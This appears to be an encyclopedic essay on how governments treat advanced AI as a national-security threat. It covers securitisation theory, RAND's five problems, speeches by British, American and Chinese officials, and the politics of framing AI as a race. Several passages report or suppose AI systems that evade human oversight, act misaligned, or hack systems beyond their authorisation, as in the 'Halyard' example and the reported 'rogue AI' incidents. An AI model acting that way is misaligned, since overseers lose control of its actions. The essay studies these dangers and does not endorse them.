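# AI as a national security threat, and whether security motives contain dangerous capabilities

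## What does it mean to treat an AI risk as a security threat?

Many governments now treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Officials describe it as a weapon in hostile hands, an asset that rivals may steal, or a system that acts outside its operators' control. Much of the concern is about extreme AI risk, the risk of mass harm from deliberate misuse of an AI system or from a system that escapes human control. A state that treats such a risk as a security threat can apply secrecy, money and legal powers that an ordinary regulator lacks. It may try to limit the dangerous technology, or it may decide that it needs the technology for itself and try to obtain it before anyone else does.

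A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it, even without the developer's consent. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause mass harm through misuse or lack of control, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a pathogen. The term refers to what a system can do, so a capability may be dangerous even if everyone who has it means well.

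### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. The concept comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. Earlier writers had mostly seen security as a condition that exists whether or not anyone talks about it. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The claim has force because a security problem, in Wæver's strict sense, could undercut the political order itself, and if that order falls, other questions matter little. Wæver also saw that this is convenient for people in power, who can always try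 to take control of an issue by declaring it a security problem.

In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde built a full framework on this idea and argued that security is a particular type of politics, applicable to economic or environmental issues as well as military ones. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) sets out the parts of their model. A securitising actor declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, which is whatever the actor wants to protect. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the actor may break rules that normally bind policy. The model also includes "functional actors", who influence the outcome without filling any of these roles, and circumstances that make a claim easier or harder to accept, such as the speaker's social position and the nature of the threat.

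Suppose a minister tells parliament that a new AI model would let criminals shut down the national power grid, and asks for authority to seize the developer's servers without a court order. The minister is the securitising actor, the country that depends on the grid is the referent object, and parliament is the audience. Seizure without a court order is the exceptional measure. The company that built the model is a functional actor, though it could become a securitising actor if its chief executive warns the public about the model. If parliament votes no, the minister has made a securitising move but has not securitised the issue.

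A yes vote would show that the minister had been persuasive, not that the model could shut down the grid. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American documents, stresses this distinction. The audience matters too. Vuori observes that a speaker may convince thousands of people that an issue is a matter of security and still gain no new powers, because those who lend moral support may not be able to grant authority. A petition from AI researchers can have a very different effect from a request to a legislature's intelligence committee, even if both use the same words.

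States sometimes take security measures without publicly arguing for them, and sometimes declare a threat and then do little about it. Judging how a government regards AI therefore requires looking at its budgets, secrecy rules and military programmes as well as its speeches.

Copenhagen School scholars mostly preferred desecuritisation, which means returning issues to ordinary politics, because emergency powers narrow debate and tend to outlast the emergency. Securitisation can also contribute to a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online introduction to the theory, attributes the dilemma to uncertainty. Other states cannot know whether the measures are defensive or offensive, so they take precautions, and everyone ends up less secure. AI can create this uncertainty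 because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker.

### Macrosecuritisation

In macrosecuritisation, the speaker wants to protect something larger than a state, such as humanity. Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the concept in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* to fill a gap in their own theory, which had concentrated on states and similar groups. Such groups easily cast one another as threats, whereas a speaker on behalf of all humanity has trouble finding an audience. Vuori lists the four claims that Buzan and Wæver nevertheless identified on this larger scale: the Cold War, the movement against nuclear weapons, climate change and the global war on terror. Each tied together many local security claims. Wide acceptance did not guarantee good results. The United States won broad agreement that terrorism was a global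 threat, then fought wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that exposed the limits of its power. Most legal systems provide for national emergencies, but a global emergency usually triggers no legal powers, and no world authority exists to use them. The best-known AI example is the 2023 statement of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It is uncertain whether major powers will act on such claims. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a historical study by the political scientist Nathan Sears that attributes most past failures to great-power rivalry.

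### Naming a threat and managing a risk

An official can take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible and call for long-term precaution. A hostile unit preparing to attack a hospital network with an AI model is a threat. Many hospitals run old, unpatched software while such models are becoming cheaper, and this is a risk that would remain even if the unit disbanded.

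Treating AI as a threat permits different actions than treating it as a risk. In the scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use, naming a threat justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. Managing a risk justifies precautions and safety margins, and aims to make the protected thing more resilient. In normal politics, the third approach, officials trade safety off against other goods. Suppose a model might help a novice make a pathogen. A government that names a threat could classify the test results, seize the weights and pursue the group it suspects. A government that manages a risk could require tests before release and require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Under normal politics, a government would weigh the model's value for medicine against its danger, and accept some danger for the sake of the benefits.

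Scholars disagree about whether risk management is a form of securitisation. Corry considers it separate, with its own advantages and dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the term "risk-based securitisation" because many official texts single AI out as a security matter even when they propose no exceptional measures. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and both sides think the risk framing can do harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can spread a permanent, diffuse sense of insecurity and lead people to police themselves.

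The researchers looked for both framings in twenty-five American texts by counting how often certain themes appeared. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20.32% of the coded passages and militarisation for 1.60%. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, militarisation was the more common theme, at 10.67% compared with 3.34% for regulation. The cause of this difference is unclear. The two bodies had different mandates and worked under different presidents, and the researchers call the evidence for a partisan explanation inconclusive. These counts also measure vocabulary rather than policy.

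Whether a text treats AI as a threat or a risk is independent of whether it aims to protect a nation or humanity. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, describe a danger to humanity but treat it as a risk, recommending research and prudent governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, took nearly the opposite position in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he argued that the "free world" needs protection and that China is the threat.

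Much of AI policy doesn't require securitisation. The 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines have similar duties. But a state that wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably have to persuade people of a security threat first.

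### Misuse, loss of control and a rival's lead

The phrase "AI threat" can refer to at least three dangers, which officials often fail to distinguish. The first is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to help them do harm. The second is loss of control, in which a system acts outside the limits its operator set. This can happen without anyone intending harm, even in a laboratory that admits only trusted staff. The third is a rival's lead, in which another state obtains better AI first. The fear is what that state could then do or demand, even if its systems work as intended and have so far hurt no one.

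A single case can involve more than one of these dangers. A foreign intelligence service that uses AI to disable a power grid is both a misuser and a rival, and a thief who steals a model may then fail to control it. But the remedies differ. A state can reduce a rival's lead by speeding up its own AI work, but this does not reduce the risk of misuse or loss of control and may well increase both. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect competitive pressure to make states less cautious and agreements harder to reach. They suggest that, in the extreme case, a state might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable advantage.

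Misuse and loss of control are more promising areas for cooperation because they endanger every state, including the one that built the system. A government that requires its developers to limit what their models can do in biology could make other countries safer even if it acts only to protect its own population. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that even rivalry can have this effect. Their example is an American rule requiring AI companies to guard their model weights better to keep them from China, which would also keep the weights from criminals.

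The argument is sound for theft, because the same security measures stop both kinds of thief. It does not carry over to the race, because a state that wants to stay ahead has to keep building more capable systems, some of them dangerous. Containment therefore depends more on which danger officials have in mind and which measure they choose than on whether they say they are protecting the nation or humanity.

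### Four forms of containment

Containment means any limit on a dangerous capability. It takes four forms:

- Denial: keeping a capability from rivals, criminals or the public.
- Hardening: making targets safer, so that a capability does less damage once it spreads.
- System control: keeping an AI system within the limits that its operator has set.
- Self-restraint: a state's choice not to build, keep or use a capability that it could have.

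An invented example shows how denial, hardening and system control differ. A frontier model named Halyard finds unknown flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them. The government of the country where it was developed forbids its export and keeps the weights on guarded servers, which is denial. Engineers run Halyard on the country's hospital, bank and power station systems and repair the flaws it finds, which is hardening. The operators confine it to approved targets, record its actions and can stop it at any time. In a year of use it never exceeds its instructions, so system control is excellent. The intelligence service then instructs Halyard to break into a neighbouring country's telephone network, and it does so.

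No safeguard has failed in this story, but the government has not practised self-restraint, and its success in the other respects has made the attack easier. Commanders are more willing to use a weapon that hits only the targets they name, so good system control increases Halyard's military value. Denial preserves the advantage by keeping the same weapon from others. Hardening at home makes the government less afraid of retaliation in kind.

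Hardening a government's own systems can also conflict with its wish to attack others. Suppose the neighbour's telephone network runs the same software as the government's own. If engineers report a flaw and the manufacturer fixes it, the intelligence service can no longer use that flaw against the neighbour. The service therefore has a reason to keep some flaws secret, which leaves its own country's networks exposed to anyone else who finds them.

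Other variations show further differences between the forms. If a thief copies the weights, denial has failed, but the repaired hospitals remain safer than before. If Halyard breaks into a supplier without authorisation while repairing a bank, system control has failed, even though no outsider had access to the model. If the developer published the weights, denial would end permanently. Defenders abroad could then use the model to harden their own networks, while criminals could use it to attack those who were slow to do so. A government that declined to build Halyard would have restrained itself completely but could still be attacked with a rival's version.

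In nearly all of these cases, the neighbour cannot tell from outside whether the guarded servers hold a repair tool or a weapon, and it cannot easily check the first government's promise of self-restraint. It therefore has a reason to build a Halyard of its own, which the first government will then describe as a threat.

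## How do security officials describe the danger?

Security officials in Britain, the United States and China all warn publicly about AI, but they describe different dangers. British intelligence chiefs talk about terrorists, hostile states and, since 2025, AI systems themselves. American officials talk mostly about rivals who might catch up, and Chinese leaders about keeping the technology under human control. Their statements are selective evidence, because an agency head has a budget to defend and secrets to keep. But they do show whom, if anyone, each official regards as the enemy and what that official wants to protect.

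### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government, drew up a scheme in 2025 that makes such statements easier to compare. Presenting it to a Senate subcommittee that March, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the best 1% of humans. His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He and Predd think that it could confront security planners with five problems:

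- Wonder weapons: the first state to obtain AGI might gain a sudden and decisive military advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate.
- Systemic shifts in power: AGI might change the balance between states more slowly, through economic growth, better-organised armed forces or influence over public opinion. The states that adopt it well could gain more than the one that invents it.
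- Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction: a model might explain the difficult steps to people who could not otherwise build such a weapon.
- Artificial entities with agency: a system might act in the world as an independent party, in pursuit of aims that its operators did not choose or cannot correct.
- Instability: states that race towards AGI, or only believe that a rival is close to it, might misjudge one another and take dangerous steps before any such system exists.

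Wonder weapons and shifts in power are both ways a rival could gain a lead, the first suddenly and the second gradually. A novice using AI to build a weapon is a case of misuse, and an artificial entity with agency is a case of lost control. Instability, unlike the other four dangers, comes from how states respond to them.

In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, an AI cyber weapon that American agencies rushed to build might be harder to control and might prompt China to rush too.

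### Britain

The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gives a public speech on threats each year. Ken McCallum's October 2025 speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), was mostly about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, and turned to AI near the end. He said terrorists were trying AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyberattacks. He said MI5 was using it too, for example to search large volumes of suspects' messages for a phrase that reveals a plot. He then raised a different, future danger from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

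McCallum names no enemy in that passage. Intelligence services usually judge a threat by an actor's intentions and abilities, but he conceded that AI "may never 'mean' us harm". He still thought it reckless to ignore the harm it might do. He wanted to protect the country, and spoke of what "Defending the Realm" might require in the years ahead without mentioning the survival of humanity. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", described himself as a tech optimist on the whole, and asked for no new powers over AI. In Corry's terms, he was describing a risk rather than a threat.

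Within weeks, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted the warning in a question about what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, which the Lords scheduled for debate on 8 January 2026. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate distinguishes two ways of losing control. Passive loss of control happens when people stop supervising a system properly, perhaps because it makes decisions too fast for them or because they trust it too much. Active loss of control happens when the system itself undermines supervision, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with human intentions or values. The Library reported that experts agreed AI systems were not yet capable of undermining human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

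McCallum was more direct on 13 October 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he warned of "the potential risks posed by AI itself" as well as misuse by human adversaries, and identified those risks as what people in the field call "the alignment problem". He said that humans had no experience of an actor that could out-think them, and that the prospect deserved serious attention, including from MI5. In 2025 he had described only the result, a system that evades control. Now he also named misalignment, the cause that researchers worry about most, and treated it as a security problem that could exist without a terrorist or a foreign state. On the same day OpenAI, the American AI company, told a committee of MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light.

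McCallum still spent more of the speech on misuse. He said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack with AI, but he gave most weight to a misuse that had not yet happened, the development of biological weapons with AI. He told journalists afterwards that a model might give dangerous knowledge to people who lack it, or generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. He was concerned that "comparatively low sophistication actors" would gain abilities if guardrails did not work.

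*MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) cites Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who considers well-resourced groups and states a more immediate concern than novices because AI amplifies expertise that someone already has. If Lentzos is right, a model that refuses a novice's questions addresses the less urgent part of the problem. A state laboratory has its own experts and may have its own models.

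McCallum used the speech to announce an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. It draws on the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Constantin reports that its task is to separate "the bluster from the realities" and to give ministers one agreed assessment instead of competing departmental views. The government will decide how to act on the assessments, according to El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Arabic account of Politico's reporting. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and hostile states. Creating a third commits staff to the subject, which is better evidence of concern than remarks in a speech, although the centre has no power to restrain anyone's AI. El Balad also reports McCallum's remark that MI5 units studying how adversaries might behave over the next five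 years find that AI is shortening those horizons.

Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) also quotes McCallum as saying that the response includes "retaining the capability edge" over those who mean Britain harm, which gives MI5 a reason to want more capable AI. He did not explain what the services should do if the systems that provide this edge are also the hardest to control.

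MI5's main adversaries are still states. CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that MI5 chief Ken McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" and named Iran and China as the other hostile states. He said cases involving such states had quadrupled over ten years and now took up more of MI5's resources than they did in the Cold War. In this account, AI mostly makes familiar adversaries faster or more skilful. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) nevertheless lists AI as a separate threat alongside Russia and Iran. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), the counter-extremism specialist Farah Pandith argues that McCallum said too little about the social media algorithms that already draw young people into extremist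 echo chambers.

The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, focuses its public warnings on hostile states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a 2026 lecture by the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne. He said the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% had links to states. Horne wants to protect essential services from Russia, China and Iran. His figures cover all kinds of cyber incidents, so they do not measure what AI has added.

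Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, warned about AI at a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026. Cyprus Mail's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that MI6 and its partners were tracking "potentially catastrophic risks". She said AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or help attackers target critical infrastructure and the cryptography that society depends on. Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) adds that she urged global preparation for complex cyber disruption. She also called for mechanisms to keep AI's capabilities from surging beyond human control, and considered it essential to work with China on this.

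A few weeks earlier McCallum had listed China among the hostile states. The two positions are compatible, because China can spy on British universities and still have its own reasons to fear a system that nobody controls. McCallum said in 2025 that there were good security grounds for a substantive relationship with Beijing. But a service that investigates Chinese agents will find it hard to share what it knows about dangerous AI with the Chinese government.

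### The United States

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, took charge of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. In a television interview on 16 October, he spoke about theft, rivals and infrastructure. Asianet Newsable reports that he called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" that AI companies and the government must guard against. To show how far people would go to "supplant our leadership", he cited the case of an OpenAI employee whom the FBI had arrested and charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He did not say that a foreign state was behind it.

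In these remarks, Clayton describes the danger as rivals taking the American lead in AI. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as states with significant technical capabilities in AI and said, "We need to stay ahead of them." The list makes more sense as a list of states that American officials already suspect of hacking and spying than as a list of competitors, since only China has companies close to the frontier.

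Clayton also had to protect the networks behind water, electricity, communications and national defence. He said that advanced AI "amplifies" the cyber threats they already face. He worried about open-source models because anyone can use them for good or "nefarious" purposes after release. In his reported remarks, he did not mention AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. That may reflect the interviewer's questions more than government doctrine, and the force did set up a committee on reporting and response that could handle such cases.

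The US intelligence agencies had a similar emphasis in their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, which described a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that President Trump argued for unfettered development to preserve the American edge over China, and wrote on social media before his September summit with Xi Jinping that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The newspaper took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

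Officials who see the danger this way naturally favor denying rivals access to AI and moving quickly themselves, and they believe that holding back would help their rivals.

### China

At the summit on 24 September 2026, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". He named no state or group as the enemy and implied that he wants to protect people in general. That is closer to a macrosecuritising claim than anything Clayton or Trump said, though he asked for no exceptional measures. The wording also suits Chinese interests, because Beijing objects to American export controls on semiconductors and has a stronger case if AI is a shared problem than if it is a contest. Xi may still be sincere, but one sentence at a state visit is weak evidence of what China would give up to keep AI under control.

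"Control" also has several meanings in Chinese policy. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI hardware and software that would be "autonomous and controllable", a phrase that refers to independence from foreign suppliers. The "holistic" national security doctrine that Xi set out in 2014 puts political security first, which means above all the rule of the Communist Party. An official who works within this doctrine could see a failure of control in a chatbot that criticises the party, a chip that Washington can withhold and an AI agent that ignores its operator, though only the last has much to do with the alignment problem.

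The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a technical document that a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2025, covers the possibility that AI systems could escape human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers older Chinese concerns about harmful content and social order. The danger it describes can come from a criminal, a careless company or the AI system itself. The framework guides developers and regulators but does not have the force of law.

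The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, tends to warn the public about more immediate dangers. In August 2025 it warned that false or malicious training data could corrupt AI systems, and it has told officials not to enter secret documents into AI tools. The threat it describes is often a foreign spy, and it wants to protect state secrets and public order. Its concerns are closer to Clayton's than to what Xi said at the White House.

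### Which dangers get the most attention?

RAND's list shows which problems officials raise and which they leave alone.

| RAND's problem | Officials and documents that raise it |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Metreweli in part, on attacks against infrastructure and cryptography |
| Systemic shifts in power | Clayton and Trump, on the American lead; McCallum, on Britain's "capability edge"; the US threat assessment of 2025 |
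| Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction | McCallum in 2026; Metreweli; China's 2025 framework |
| Artificial entities with agency | McCallum in 2025 and 2026; Metreweli; Xi, in general terms; China's 2025 framework |
| Instability | Nobody directly, though Metreweli came close when she urged talks with China |

Cyberattacks are the subject that British and American officials have most in common, but they don't fit the table well. Mitre and Predd were concerned with a single weapon that decides a conflict immediately. McCallum, Horne and Clayton mostly describe more of the intrusions that hospitals, power companies and government departments already face, which AI may make quicker and cheaper. Officials can speak confidently about these attacks because agencies have case files on them. No agency has a comparable record of biological attacks with AI, and McCallum ranked that danger first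 among misuses because of how bad it could be.

It is less surprising that no official dwells on instability, because an official who calls a race dangerous has to count his own government's programme as part of the danger. Clayton can say the United States must stay ahead of four rivals, but he would find it awkward to add that the effort might frighten them into acting rashly.

McCallum and the Chinese framework both treat misalignment as a threat in its own right, and Metreweli's demand that "humans, not algorithms" stay in control suggests a similar concern. An agency that takes this threat seriously has to change how it works. MI5 can recruit an informer in a terrorist cell or follow a courier, but a misaligned model has no associates to approach, and the company that trained it holds most of the evidence about its behaviour. This may be why the new British centre relies on the AI Security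 Institute.

### A survey of practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical or academic experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Their answers were anonymous, which makes them a useful check on public speeches. The think tank asked them up to 70 questions, some multiple-choice and some open-ended, about cybersecurity, intelligence, military planning and weapons of mass destruction. Of the respondents, 47% had worked in the defence department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies. Many had worked in more than one place, and nearly a quarter had at least 20 years in government.

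The respondents do not represent the whole security establishment. The researchers sought out practitioners with relevant experience, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample may over-represent people who think AI matters a great deal. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and some respondents skipped questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported and was a partner in the project. These limitations do not invalidate the answers, but small differences between percentages mean little.

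When respondents ranked threats to American national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and automated disinformation came next. Adversaries can include both terrorists and foreign governments, so the result does not show whether respondents agree more with McCallum about low-skilled attackers or with Clayton about rival states. In written answers about biological weapons, respondents disagreed on this point, with some naming small groups as the main danger and others naming state programmes. A third of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapon development, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years.

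A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI system in cyberspace, none were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on implementation.

The survey also covered the danger that officials avoid discussing in public. Among respondents, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 72% were at least moderately concerned about an arms race in AI for nuclear command and control. Many feared an accident more than a planned attack, and 62% named a mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warning among the top risks of using AI in nuclear command and control.

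The researchers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. Forty per cent of respondents put the chance that AI would cause one by 2050 at 5% or more. The researchers also asked what level of risk respondents would accept, and 61% of those who answered both questions estimated a risk at or above their own limit. These estimates are guesses about an unprecedented event, and government experience does not make anyone a reliable forecaster of it. But they do show that many practitioners consider the present course too dangerous by their own standards.

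In cybersecurity, 85% wanted oversight in place before systems reached the capabilities in question, and 93% favoured some regulatory standard. They disagreed on its form, with 36% preferring a mixture of federal and sector rules, 31% separate standards for each sector, and 26% mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

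## Why did the security framing gain ground?

The practitioners in that survey wanted oversight before dangerous systems arrived, but this does not explain why governments adopted the language of security when they did, or why they applied it to some dangers and not others. Four explanations are plausible. Officials may be responding to capabilities AI systems have demonstrated. Agencies may stress the threats that suit their own powers and budgets. Companies may invoke China to win support and avoid regulation. People who work on AI safety may describe their work as security so that a new government will continue it. All four could be true at once, but they predict different timing and wording.

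### Demonstrated capability

If officials respond to evidence, security language should increase after test results and incidents, and it should focus on the dangers they revealed. The early record fits this pattern poorly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which appeared three years before ChatGPT. The commission was worried about what a rival might build, at a time when no AI system could have carried out a cyberattack by itself.

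In the autumn of 2026, the security framing seems to have gained ground in response to test results and actual incidents. AI models' scores on hacking tests had risen steadily, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, executives of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their tools from hacking "in unintended ways". Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to produce recommendations. According to TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change*, its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, most of which the tests and incidents had already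 raised.

Trump gave a different reason for creating the force, saying it would ensure that America continued to lead the world. He had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". The incidents help explain when he created the force and what work he gave it, but not how he described it.

### Powers and budgets

An agency that follows its own interests is likely to describe AI as the kind of problem it already handles, so defence bodies would see adversaries and regulators would see risks to manage. The study of American texts gives this some support. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, used even more military vocabulary than the commission's, with militarisation making up 43.7% of the coded passages. A 2024 State Department statement did not present any rival as a threat or anything as needing protection. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute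 such differences mainly to each body's structure and mandate.

But the Congressional Research Service doesn't command troops or buy weapons. Its report was titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so the subject alone could explain the security vocabulary. The researchers also did not compare budgets, so half of this explanation is untested.

Better evidence comes from a case in which several agencies had to use the same new term. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order's purpose clause is about creativity, science and medicine. The Pentagon supplied the military meaning in November, when it renamed its AI office accordingly and the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to "ensure decisive military superiority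 across every domain". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) adds that existing programmes continued without interruption.

The Pentagon presented AI as a source of military power, but that May, under the same president, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had presented it mostly as something to measure. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations and said it wanted to expand its "AI measurement efforts". One of the consortium's six groups works on chemical and biological security, and the others deal with matters such as testing, documentation and bias.

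### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use rivalry with China to justify what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules and reaching the most advanced AI first. His main evidence about companies is what they wrote to the US government in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan:

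- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and said that a patchwork of regulations could undermine America's lead.
- Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and said this would protect national security and help innovation.
- Amazon said open markets and "technological dynamism" best served national security.
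- Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to build up its own ability to assess any powerful AI system.

These letters show that companies used the argument, but not that it persuaded anyone, because the administration already agreed. Trump's order of January 2025 had made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google quoted that phrase in its submission. Older examples support Abiri's case better. For a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg prepared a talking point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American AI development would hand power to adversaries.

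The argument has had mixed success in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept content controls, security assessments and algorithm registration. He admits this evidence is circumstantial because Chinese officials deliberate in private. It is also weak evidence of lobbying, since the Chinese government has its own reasons to want fast development.

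September 2026 was a harder test of the idea that company lobbying was the main source of the race language. Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. If the idea were right, officials should have begun to drop the language. Instead, Trump dismissed the concerns, and the White House wrote on its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." The companies still got something close to what OpenAI had asked for in 2025, since the accord they signed was voluntary.

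More broadly, Abiri argues that the sacrifice would not be worthwhile even if everyone who defends it were sincere. It makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He disputes all three claims. On the first, he cites Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on the site fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. However, user preferences are a poor guide to military usefulness. A model that people like no better than its rival may still be much better at breaking into networks.

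### Security as a refuge for safety work

If security language protects safety work from hostile politicians, we would expect an institute to change its vocabulary when the politics change but keep doing much the same work. Britain and the United States have both renamed their AI safety institutes since the start of 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 under a Conservative government, with a promise, quoted by eWeek, to "explore all the risks" of AI. On 11 February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported two days later that Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Kyle (2025)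 wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Officials presented the rebrand partly as continuity. DIGIT quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had focused on security from the start. The government also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). The security framing protected work that already looked like security, but not the institute's other work. Kyle's examples were all cases of people misusing AI, and none involved systems that escape control.

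The change of government in Washington is a more likely cause of the renaming than Britain's own, which does not explain the timing because Labour had been in power since July 2024 and had kept the old name for seven months. A minister who wanted to keep working with the Americans had good reason to drop a word that Vance had just ridiculed, though Kyle did not give this as his reason. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he made an economic case for the work, rejecting "doomsayers" but saying that Britain could not have AI-driven growth without mitigating the risks.

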